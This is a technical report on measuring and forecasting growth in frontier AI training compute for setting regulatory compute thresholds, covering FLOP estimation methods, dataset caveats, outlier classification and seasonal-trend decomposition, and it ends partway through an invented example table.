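# Measuring Persistent Growth in Frontier AI Training Compute

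## Training compute, compute thresholds and the question of lasting growth

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Regulators have used it to decide which models need extra oversight, applying rules to any model trained with more than a set amount, called a compute threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade, so a threshold that almost no model reaches in one year may cover many models a few years later. Anyone who sets or revises a threshold needs to know how fast the largest runs are growing and whether the growth will last, and a single record-breaking run is not enough to establish either.

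### Counting operations

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. A training run repeatedly passes data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Nearly all of this work is adding and multiplying numbers with a fractional part, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

FLOP here always means a total number of operations, whereas chip makers quote a speed in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take some 53,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 4,000 chips working for three months. Real clusters run below their rated speed, so the actual number of chips would be higher.

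### Why the scale is logarithmic

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the growth in compute for notable machine learning systems at a factor of 350 million over 13 years. On a chart with a linear scale where the newest run is ten centimetres tall, all the runs from the first ten years would be under about a millimetre, too short to compare.

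A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same height. One such factor is an order of magnitude, or OOM. Constant exponential growth then becomes a straight line, and the slope of the line is the growth rate. If runs start at C₀ and grow by a factor g each year, then after t years

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

The slope, log₁₀ g, is the growth in OOM per year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g, or about 3.6 divided by the slope. For growth of 5x a year, the slope is 0.7 OOM and the doubling time is 5.2 months. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of the inputs to AI from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives these values for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year for the growth rate.

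| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 40 months |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 6x | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 12 months |

Small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. Sastry and colleagues say that compute doubled roughly every six months over 13 years, but doubling exactly every six months would have multiplied it by 67 million, about a fifth of the growth they report. The average doubling time must have been closer to five and a half months. Over the next five years, growth of 4x a year would multiply the compute used in the largest training run by about 1,000, and growth of 6x a year would multiply it by nearly 8,000.

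### Why regulators count compute

Regulators would like to measure a model's risk, but nobody can do so before the model exists. A developer can, however, calculate training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and has every reason to do so because a large run costs millions of dollars. Compute is also inexpensive to measure. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider could check a customer's usage without seeing the model or its data. Sastry and colleagues stress that large runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset once it is public.

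Growth in training compute matters because compute is related to what models can do. Researchers have observed regularities, called scaling laws, in which a model's loss, a measure of prediction error, falls smoothly as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* (2024) calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

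A high compute threshold also excludes small firms and university groups, because they can't afford training runs that large. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. These estimates assume an optimistic rental price and leave out staff and earlier experiments.

Still, their case for compute is modest. Compute correlates only loosely with loss, as does loss with capability and capability with risk. They conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, with the choice of safeguards left mostly to later tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. Objections to compute as a measure have multiplied since, but *Beyond Training*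 (2026), which is largely about what thresholds miss once a model is in use, still calls them a useful pre-screen at the training stage.

The two best-known thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, in a 2023 United States executive order that has since been revoked. The tenfold gap between them equals 17 months of growth at 5x a year. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model with an officially reported figure above 10^26, and they placed the range from 10^26 to 10^27 beyond the frontier at the time. The largest training run now known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, falls within that range at about 5×10^26. The difficulty, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that the threshold stays fixed while the compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months.

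### Four shapes behind one record

Suppose that, in a hypothetical series, the largest training runs have grown 5x a year and the trend line puts this January's largest run at 10^26 FLOP. That month, a developer announces a run of 5×10^26 FLOP. This is five times what the trend predicts, or a year early, and four different histories could have produced it.

A record training run may be consistent with steady growth, because runs never fall exactly on the trend line and a record may be ordinary scatter. Epoch AI compared real models with such a trend. Starting from OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020, at 3×10^23 FLOP, growth of 5x a year predicts 3×10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 8×10^25 by December 2023. The largest models released on those dates, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 2×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP, both within a factor of two of the prediction. A fivefold departure from the trend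 would be consistent with steady growth only if earlier runs had varied considerably more than these did.

A very large training run may be a one-off, far above the trend and with no later runs of its size. The usual examples are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind. Most of their compute went into simulating games, and Epoch AI left both out of its preferred fit because they would have skewed the trend.

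A level shift is a lasting jump. For example, developers might decide once to spend several times more on each run, after which growth resumes at the old rate from the higher base. A change in growth rate alters the slope, and the record is the first run to make that visible. The table extends the invented series under each history, with growth rising to 10x a year in the last row.

| Shape | Largest new run after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
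|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 2.2×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 2.5×10^27 |
| One-off run | 2.2×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 2.5×10^27 |
| Level shift | 1.1×10^27 | 2.5×10^27 | 1.3×10^28 |
| Faster growth | 1.6×10^27 | 5×10^27 | 5×10^28 |

Steady growth and a one-off run lead to the same forecast, but the analyst should include the record when fitting the line only if it is ordinary scatter, because a one-off would distort the fit. A level shift and faster growth are hard to tell apart because the gap between them grows slowly. They differ by a factor of 1.4 after six months and a factor of 2 after a year, which is about the size of the misses in Epoch AI's exercise. The gap takes two years to reach a factor of 4.

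On the day of the announcement, the data provide no evidence about whether a jump in training compute will last. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, classify outliers by their effect on later observations. Their method measures the error between each observation and the model's prediction, then finds which type of outlier best explains the errors from a given date onward. When the outlier is the last observation, there is only one error to explain, and every type explains it perfectly. They conclude that the data cannot reveal the type of an outlier at the very end of a series.

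Chen and Liu's scheme also includes a temporary change, a jump of which a constant fraction survives from each period to the next. If the fraction is zero, the jump is a one-off, and if it is one, the jump is a level shift. At 0.7, the value they recommend for detecting such changes, about a quarter of the jump remains after four periods. A developer's burst of spending that rivals only partly match would look like a temporary change. None of Chen and Liu's four types is a change in growth rate. Adding one would not help an analyst classify a jump when it first appears, because a single point above the trend line is compatible with any steeper slope that starts there.

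### Two meanings of persistence

Persistence in compute growth can mean two things. In this report, sustained growth means that the growth rate stays positive over many successive runs and several developers. Shock persistence is about whether surprises have lasting effects, for example whether the series stays permanently higher after a run comes in above the trend or drifts back.

Economists developed the second idea for national output. Campbell and Mankiw (1987), in *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?*, asked how much a forecast of output five or ten years ahead should fall when current output is 1 percent lower than its history implied. If output always returns to a fixed trend, the forecast should barely change. Their estimates for the postwar United States implied that it should fall by more than 1 percent.

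Two simple models mark the difference. Let y be the logarithm of compute, b the growth per period and e a fresh surprise:

- Trend-stationary series: y(t) = a + b × t + u(t), where u is a deviation that dies away
- Random walk with drift: y(t) = y(t−1) + b + e(t)

The trend-stationary series and the random walk with drift here grow at the same average rate. After a surprise, a trend-stationary series returns to a fixed trend line. In a random walk, each value builds on the last, so a surprise permanently shifts all later values. For the invented record, with growth at 5x a year, the forecast for five years later is about 3×10^29 FLOP if the surprise fades, the same as before the announcement. If the surprise is permanent, the forecast is about 1.6×10^30 FLOP, and it stays five times higher at every later date.

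So growth can be sustained while surprises fade. In a random walk with b equal to zero, the effect of a surprise is permanent, but the series has no tendency to grow, so evidence for one kind of persistence is not evidence for the other. Shock persistence is also a matter of degree, since some fraction of a surprise may last while the rest fades. Campbell and Mankiw thought the size of that fraction was more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether surprises last.

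Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, allowed each trend one break. For a set of long American series, the break was a drop in level at the crash of 1929, and for postwar output it was a change of slope after 1973. With the break included, most of the series returned to trend after ordinary shocks, and only rare large events had lasting effects. Training compute could well behave in the same way, with a level shift every few years in a series that otherwise returns to trend. An analyst who ignored those shifts would then wrongly conclude that ordinary shocks also had lasting effects.

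### What a misreading costs

This example assumes a regulator who wants the threshold to keep pace with the largest runs, so that it covers the frontier and little else. Whether thresholds should rise at all is a separate dispute. In the invented series, if the regulator mistakes a one-off run for a level shift and raises the threshold fivefold, the ordinary frontier models that the rule was meant to cover fall below it for about a year. Mistaking the run for faster growth is worse, because a threshold that then rises tenfold a year ends up 20 times too high after two years.

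The opposite mistake is to dismiss a level shift as a one-off outlier. The threshold then stays on the old trend line, five times lower than intended, and the rule covers models a year earlier than planned. Developers have to file more reports, and the regulator has to read them. This extra work is a real burden, but a later revision can end it, whereas nobody can recall a risky model once a threshold that was too high has allowed its weights to become public.

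Mistaking faster growth for a level shift is easy to miss because it does little harm at first, but the forecast is too low by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two and 8 after three. A regulator who mistakes ordinary scatter for a real change will rewrite the rule whenever one developer finishes early.

### The order of the measurement

Waiting for the next run is not enough to avoid these errors. An analyst first needs the compute of each run, which an outsider usually has to estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that even regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures. Dated estimates for many runs then form a time series. The analyst separates the slow trend from any calendar pattern and from the remainder, tests whether growth lasts and whether surprises fade, and looks for dates when the level or the growth rate changed. These tests come mostly from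 economics, where series are longer. Campbell and Mankiw, for example, had 155 quarterly observations. Developers have seldom disclosed their compute in the most recent years, so data on chips and spending provide an outside check. The resulting growth rate can inform where to set a threshold and when to revise it, provided that training compute is still the right quantity to measure.

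## From training runs to a time series

Some developers publish the training compute of their models. If a developer publishes only facts about the run, such as the size of the model or the number of chips, an analyst has to calculate the total. The two standard methods are to calculate it from the model and its training data or from the hardware. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, for an analyst to try both.

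### Counting operations from the model and its data

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer makes a forward pass and a backward pass through the model. On the forward pass the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. On the backward pass the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes about 4 FLOP per parameter because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer needs two calculations of roughly the same size as its forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other how it depends on the layer's inputs. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

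training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token counts again each time the developer reuses it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report by Meta's Llama Team, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8×10^25, presumably from the same formula.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in its passage, which grows with the length of the passage. Nvidia's published layer-by-layer count for this model includes it and gives 2.17×10^16 FLOP for a passage of 8,192 tokens. That is 9 percent more per token than the simple formula, and it raises the total to 4.1×10^25 FLOP. Near the end of training, Meta used passages of up to 131,072 tokens, for which Nvidia's method gives more than twice the simple figure per token. But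 the long-passage stage used only about 800 billion tokens. If the 15.6 trillion includes them, they add at most 7 percent to the total.

Mixture-of-experts models can cause a much larger error because they send each token through only some of their parameters. The analyst should count only the active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, does in its comparison of open models. If a model had a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion were active, using the full count would overstate its training compute by a factor of 20.

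Training compute depends as much on the number of tokens as on the number of parameters. *ÜberWeb* puts Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B at 3.7×10^23 FLOP and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B at 1.6×10^23. The Qwen model is little more than half the size, but Alibaba trained it on four times as many tokens.

### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware calculation needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

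Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training work. Delays in memory and in the network between chips keep it well below 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

Meta's summary of the Llama 3.1 models, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia rates that chip at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format behind Meta's utilisation figures. Meta reports utilisation of 38 to 43 percent across the stages of the run, and about 400 trillion operations per second from each chip in the main configuration of 16,384 chips. The estimate is then

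(30.84×10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (400×10^12) ≈ 4.4×10^25 FLOP

This is 17 percent above the first estimate. Much of the gap may come from interruptions. Meta's chips spent a little over 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training and lost the rest to faults and maintenance. If the chip-hours include the lost time, the useful work comes to about 4.0×10^25 FLOP.

| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
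|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8×10^25 |
| Layer-by-layer count | 4.1×10^25 |
| Chip-hours at the speed Meta reports | 4.4×10^25 |
| The same, with a tenth of the time lost | 4.0×10^25 |
| Chip-hours at an assumed 30% utilisation | 3.3×10^25 |
| Chip-hours at an assumed 50% utilisation | 5.5×10^25 |

The last two rows are closer to the position of an outsider, who usually has a good idea of the chips but not of their utilisation. Borrowing a utilisation rate from elsewhere is risky. Nvidia's software for training this model reached 54 percent on 2,304 chips, and that rate would give 6.0×10^25. A wrong guess about the number format can double the estimate, since Nvidia rates the same chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format. The length of the run is also easy to get wrong. Meta's report lists hardware failures over 54 days, but those days were only part of the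 run. Dividing the chip-hours by 16,384 chips gives at least 78 days for the whole run.

In normal cases the two methods agree fairly well. When Epoch AI applied both to a few models, the estimates differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. For Meta's earlier Llama 2 70B, a worked entry in the *Records* part of Epoch AI's documentation gives 7.7×10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4×10^23 from the model and data. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually depends on a guess about utilisation. Its database lists parameter counts for 2,377 of 3,731 models, but this kind of utilisation for only 63.

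### Work that the estimates leave out

The two methods can agree even if both totals are incomplete. The 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B cover only pre-training, when the model learns to predict text. They don't include post-training, when developers adjust the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

Some post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes roughly 6 more. To count this compute, an analyst would need the number of tokens the model generated, including those in attempts not used for training, but developers seldom publish that number. Chip-hours cover reinforcement learning only if the developer included it, and chips usually run further below their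 peak speed when generating text than when training.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, raises a similar problem. For Llama 3, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and used a second model to pick the best one. A compute estimate based only on the chosen answers would miss the compute used to generate the others. The omission is probably small for Llama 3, because generating a trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8×10^23 FLOP, or 2 percent of the pre-training run. Meta also avoided the more complex forms of reinforcement learning. The missing share could be large for a model whose developer relied on them heavily.

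Analysts don't treat generated data consistently, either. Epoch AI's totals for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero include the compute used to simulate the games that supplied their training data, whereas the formula 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out any compute used to generate a language model's training data.

Analysts deliberately leave out the trial versions that researchers build before the final run. Epoch AI recommends this partly because developers rarely report these trials. Some are tiny, such as Meta's tests to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which each used at most 10^22 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the final run. Together, though, research and experiments can cost more than the final run. According to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending on compute.

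If every compute estimate is 20 percent too low, the trend line on a log scale shifts down but keeps its slope, so the omission doesn't affect the estimated growth rate. An uncounted share that grows over time makes the estimated growth rate too low. For example, if true compute grows 5x a year and the uncounted share rises steadily from zero to half over six years, the estimates would show growth of about 4.5x a year.

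### Epoch AI's database

Most published work on training compute draws on Epoch AI's database, which began with just over 120 models described in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*. The 2024 study of frontier models had compute estimates for 333 notable models, and the database now has estimates for 1,429 of its 3,731 models. The remaining entries, more than 60 percent, can't contribute to a compute series because they lack estimates.

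To enter the database, a model must have a learning component, its developer must have trained it, and reliable documents must show that it exists. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* has stricter criteria for notable models. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance on a recognised test, or historical significance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch AI's staff can add others at their discretion.

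These rules have changed. The 2024 study required only 1,000 citations and had no cost rule. The cost rule complicates measuring growth because cost rises with compute. Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the cost threshold rises with that model's cost, and new models below the threshold have to qualify in some other way. Citations take years to accumulate, so a recent model is more likely to enter because it was expensive. This could make compute among notable models appear to grow faster than it did.

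Epoch AI gives each record a grade, with a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The last column of the table converts each range into time, assuming growth of 5x a year.

| Grade | Range around the estimate | Typical evidence | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | The developer reports the total or nearly all the inputs | 8 months |
| Likely | 10x either way | An important input is ambiguous | 17 months |
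| Speculative | 31x either way | The analyst relies on plausible ranges for chips and time | 26 months |

Epoch AI grades a record by the most uncertain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade indicates. But its example of a speculative record is GPT-4, whose compute it estimated from secondhand reports. A factor of 31 in either direction from 2×10^25 FLOP gives a range of about 6×10^23 to 6×10^26. GPT-4's estimate differed from the 5x trend's prediction by a factor of 1.5, but the estimate itself could be off by far more than that, so the close fit is weaker evidence of steady growth than it first appears.

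Random errors affect a trend less than they affect a single estimate because they tend to average out across runs, though errors that share a cause do not. In a hypothetical sample of 60 runs spread evenly over six years, all graded Likely, random estimation error alone would give a growth rate of 5x an uncertainty range of about 4.2x to 5.9x.

When Epoch AI knows little about either a model or its training hardware, it sometimes estimates training compute from the model's test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then reads off the compute that would produce the new model's score. But better algorithms can also raise scores, so if developers learned to get more from the same compute, this method would show growth in compute that never took place. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency, and it labels these estimates so that analysts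 can remove them.

The database also changes after publication. Epoch AI adds prominent models within days or weeks, but others can take months, so the latest part of any series is incomplete. A new estimate for an old model can also push another model out of the top ten for its release date. Changes in scope also affect the series. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the documentation covered only notable models until July 2025, when it expanded to every model on record. Analysts should save a dated copy of the data and say which copy they used.

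#### Release dates

Each record gives the date when the developer published, announced or released the model, which may be months after training ended. A constant delay moves the trend line to the right without changing its slope. If compute grows 5x a year and the delay is six months, the largest run in progress or awaiting release is about 2.2 times as large as the run behind the newest release. If the delay grew from three months to nine over six years, true growth of 5x a year would look like 4.4x a year.

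When Epoch AI knows only the year of a release, it enters 1 July as the date, and when it knows only the month, it enters the 15th. These conventions hardly affect a long-term trend, but an analyst looking for seasonal patterns could mistake a cluster of models dated 1 July for a summer peak.

### Which runs go into the series

The broadest series includes every notable model with a compute estimate. It shows what the field as a whole is doing, but small models can outnumber the large ones that thresholds are meant to cover.

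A running top-N series follows the frontier more closely. It includes each model that ranked among the N largest to date when it was released, and the model stays in the series after larger ones overtake it. Analysts usually leave out models fine-tuned from existing ones, because including them would count the original training again. Epoch AI has used different values of N, with *Records* defining frontier models as the top five at release and *Overview* (2025) using the top ten.

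The analyst can instead follow one developer, keep only the largest run up to each date, or combine each quarter's runs into one value. Following one developer helps check whether growth extends across companies, but each developer has few models.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI reported the following growth rates for models released up to May 2024. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute, then repeated the fit on random resamples of the models to get an interval for each rate.

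| Series | Start | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Running top 10 | 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
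| Meta's top models | July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

The intervals are at the 90 percent level, but the study labels those for the top 10 language models and for Meta as 90 percent in one place and 80 percent in another.

The 9.5x figure is the easiest to misuse because it includes a period of catching up. Language models in 2017 were much smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds, and their developers spent several years closing the gap. From mid-2020, when the largest language models had reached the overall frontier, growth was about 5x. Extending the 9.5x line into the future would wrongly assume that the catching up continued. The top 10 rate of 5.3x also averages over a probable slowdown around 2018. Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as the best summary of all the series.

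Small samples can also make growth estimates unreliable. Using only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, the study found growth of 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. With a wider set of OpenAI's large models, the estimate fell by half.

The measured growth rate also depends on how the frontier is defined. Epoch AI earlier defined it as models well above the average for their two-year period, which gives 3.7x a year on the same data instead of 5.3x. The choice of series would have mattered even more to a forecaster in June 2020, when the data showed growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the top 10. Over three years, those rates lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of ten.

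Within the top-N definition, the choice of N makes little difference. Epoch AI tried every value from 5 to 20 and found growth between 5.15x and 5.44x. This is reassuring, but the samples overlap. Every model in the top 5 is also in the top 20, so an error in the estimate for a very large run would affect all sixteen results.

Missing data can affect the growth estimate more than the choice of N. In a separate analysis of 63 top-10 models released since 2018, Epoch AI measured growth in the three main inputs to the hardware calculation. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and training time 1.53x. Their product is 3.6x, but training compute grew 4.2x, because each input was missing for different models. When Epoch AI used only models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3x, in line with the direct estimate.

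These rates have since been updated. By September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010, within the interval from the year before. The definition of notable had meanwhile gained its cost rule, which may explain some of the increase in the rate. The current figure of 5x a year is for language models in the top 5 since 2020. It closely matches the 5.0x that the 2024 study found for the top 10, but the two results share several years of data, so the later one is only partly a fresh test. Developers have also disclosed less about the newest runs.

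### Why a running maximum looks persistent

A running maximum is the simplest way to show the frontier. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* provides one based on Epoch AI's data, with a value for each month since 2010 and a warning that recent months may change. The series shows the size of the largest run anyone is known to have completed, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a jump will last.

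If x(t) is the largest new run in a period and M(t) is the running maximum, then

M(t) = the larger of M(t−1) and x(t)

So M can't fall. After a one-off run, it stays at the record until the trend catches up. The invented series below shows this, in units of 10^25 FLOP. Its underlying trend grows 5x a year, the fourth quarter has a one-off run at about five times the trend, and two quarters have no releases.

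| Quarter | Largest new run | Running maximum | Gaps filled with last value | Gaps filled by interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 15 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | none | 15 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 11 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 8 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The running maximum removes the fall from 15 to 5, which is the evidence that the jump was a one-off. It also overstates the growth rate, since a line through the running maximum gives 6.4x a year and a line through the six actual observations gives 4.5x.

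A running maximum would rise even without growth. If 100 runs came from the same unchanging distribution, about five of them would set records on average, counting the first. If the standard deviation were half an order of magnitude, the final record would be around 18 times the typical run. Most of that rise would come early, but in a short series it might easily be mistaken for sustained growth.

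Taking the maximum also favours estimates that are too high. If three developers complete runs of the same size and each estimate has Epoch AI's Confident grade, the largest estimate will typically be about 1.8 times the true value. That error stays in the series until a larger run replaces it or someone revises the estimate.

A running top-N series has a milder form of the problem. New entries can be smaller than the record, so the series can show that an unusually large run was a one-off. But the training compute a model needs to enter the top N can never fall. If every developer went back to much smaller runs, the series would gain few or no new points. To detect a decline, an analyst therefore also needs to look at runs below the cut-off.

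### Empty quarters

Developers release models at irregular times, but many time series methods expect one value at regular intervals. A quarterly series can use the compute of the largest new run or the average logarithm of compute for the few largest. The largest run is sensitive to the number of releases. With the same scatter as before, the largest of eight runs will typically use 2.7 times as much compute as the largest of two, so an increase in releases can look like growth in compute.

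Some quarters will have no value. If frontier releases come at random and average two per quarter, about one quarter in seven will be empty. For a single developer with two frontier releases a year, about six quarters in ten will be empty.

The easiest remedy is to repeat the last value, but this creates flat stretches followed by jumps and makes neighbouring quarters look more alike than the evidence warrants. Interpolation draws a straight line between the known values on the logarithmic scale, as in the last column of the table. The result looks more plausible, but the sixth-quarter value depends on a run from the seventh quarter, so nobody could have calculated it at the time. Interpolation also removes the scatter that an analyst needs to judge whether a new run is unusual.

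Longer periods leave fewer gaps but also fewer observations. Six years of data make 24 quarters but only 12 half-years, and half-years would hide most of any seasonal pattern. It is better to keep the quarters and treat the missing values as unknown. A state-space model, for example, describes how the underlying level changes from one quarter to the next and updates its estimate only when a quarter has a training run. The estimate becomes less certain with each quarter that has no run.

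An analyst can estimate a growth rate by fitting a line directly to the dated runs, as Epoch AI did, without placing them on a regular grid. Standard methods that compare one quarter with the next or look for a pattern that repeats each year do require the grid. Anyone who uses these methods on training compute should report how many quarters were empty and repeat the analysis with the gaps filled in a different way.

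## Separating trend, seasonal pattern and remainder

A quarterly series of training compute reflects several influences at once. The largest runs grow over the years, some quarters may regularly bring larger runs than others, and individual runs land above or below the general path. Decomposition splits each value into these parts. If y is the base-10 logarithm of compute, the additive model is

y(t) = T(t) + S(t) + R(t)

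where T is the trend, S the seasonal component and R the remainder. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities, so in FLOP the model reads

compute = 10^T × 10^S × 10^R

On a log10 scale, a seasonal value of +0.10 means 26 percent more compute than the trend, whether the trend is at 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. A fixed number of FLOP added each first quarter would dominate the early years and be negligible in the later ones.

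Suppose the trend in log10 compute rises by 0.175 a quarter, which is 5x a year, and the seasonal values for the four quarters are +0.10, −0.05, −0.10 and +0.05. Between the first and second quarters, log compute rises by 0.025, so compute grows by 6 percent. Between the third and fourth, log compute rises by 0.325, so compute more than doubles. The trend grows by 50 percent in both cases, but anyone comparing neighbouring quarters would see growth slow sharply and then speed up every year.

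### How STL works

In 1990, Robert Cleveland and three colleagues published STL (seasonal-trend decomposition using loess), a widely used decomposition method. Loess draws a smooth curve one date at a time. For each date, it fits a short line to the neighbouring points, giving less weight to distant ones, and takes the line's height at that date. In the middle of a series, a nine-quarter window gives 22 percent of the weight to the central quarter, 21 percent to each quarter beside it, and none to the two at the edges.

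The free-software project Debian distributes a Python port of the original code. For quarterly data, its inner loop runs as follows:

1. Subtract the current estimate of the trend from the series. On the first pass this estimate is zero.
2. Collect all the first quarters, all the second quarters and so on. Smooth each group across the years with loess, extend it by one year at both ends, and put the groups back in date order.
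3. Apply a low-pass filter to the result. The filter takes moving averages over four, four and three quarters, then smooths with loess, so that only slow movement is left.
4. Subtract this slow movement from the smoothed groups. The difference is the seasonal component.
5. Subtract the seasonal component from the original series.
6. Smooth what is left with loess to get a new trend, and return to the first step.

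The third and fourth steps keep growth out of the seasonal component. In a rising series, fourth quarters are on average higher than first quarters because they come later, and the first pass wrongly assigns part of that difference to the seasonal component. Repeating the loop corrects this because each pass starts from a better estimate of the trend.

An outer loop deals with outliers. After the inner loop has run, it calculates the remainder for each quarter and gives the quarter a weight:

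u = |R| ÷ (6 × median of |R|)

weight = (1 − u²)² if u is below 1, and 0 otherwise

The inner loop then runs again, using these weights to smooth the seasonal groups and the trend. A quarter with a very large remainder loses its influence on both. The port's notes also report a bug in how the original code finds the median, so two programs may give different results when the outer loop is on.

#### Window settings

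The analyst must choose how many values each smoother uses. The seasonal window is measured in years because each group contains one value per year. R Documentation's *Seasonal Decomposition of Time Series by Loess*, the manual page for a common implementation, cites Cleveland and colleagues' recommended minimum of seven. A longer window makes the seasonal pattern change more slowly, and a "periodic" setting keeps it the same throughout the series.

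For the trend, the manual gives a default window of the next odd number at or above

1.5 × period ÷ (1 − 1.5 ÷ seasonal window)

With four quarters in a year and a seasonal window of seven, the formula gives 7.6, so the trend window is nine quarters. A shorter trend window lets the trend bend more easily, and a very long one makes it almost straight.

The number of passes matters less. For well-behaved data, the authors recommend two to five inner passes and no outer loop, according to Debian's copy of the code. For data with outliers, they recommend one or two inner passes and about three outer ones, or as many as ten outer ones if the outliers are extreme.

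### An invented series

The series below is invented. Its trend starts at 24.0, or 10^24 FLOP, and rises by 0.175 a quarter. Its seasonal pattern is the one described above. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a factor of 1.8 either way. In quarter 12, a one-off run adds 0.8, a factor of 6.3.

The last three columns are the STL estimates, computed with a nine-quarter trend window, five inner passes and no outer loop. The seasonal pattern is fixed because 20 quarters contain only five values for each season, fewer than the smallest recommended window. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

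| Quarter | Noise | y | Trend | Seasonal | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.16 | 24.26 | 24.27 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| 2 | +0.05 | 24.18 | 24.38 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| 3 | +0.36 | 24.61 | 24.48 | −0.14 | +0.27 |
| 4 | +0.19 | 24.77 | 24.58 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| 5 | +0.02 | 24.82 | 24.67 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| 6 | −0.36 | 24.47 | 24.74 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| 7 | −0.29 | 24.66 | 24.86 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
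| 8 | −0.24 | 25.04 | 25.05 | +0.14 | −0.15 |
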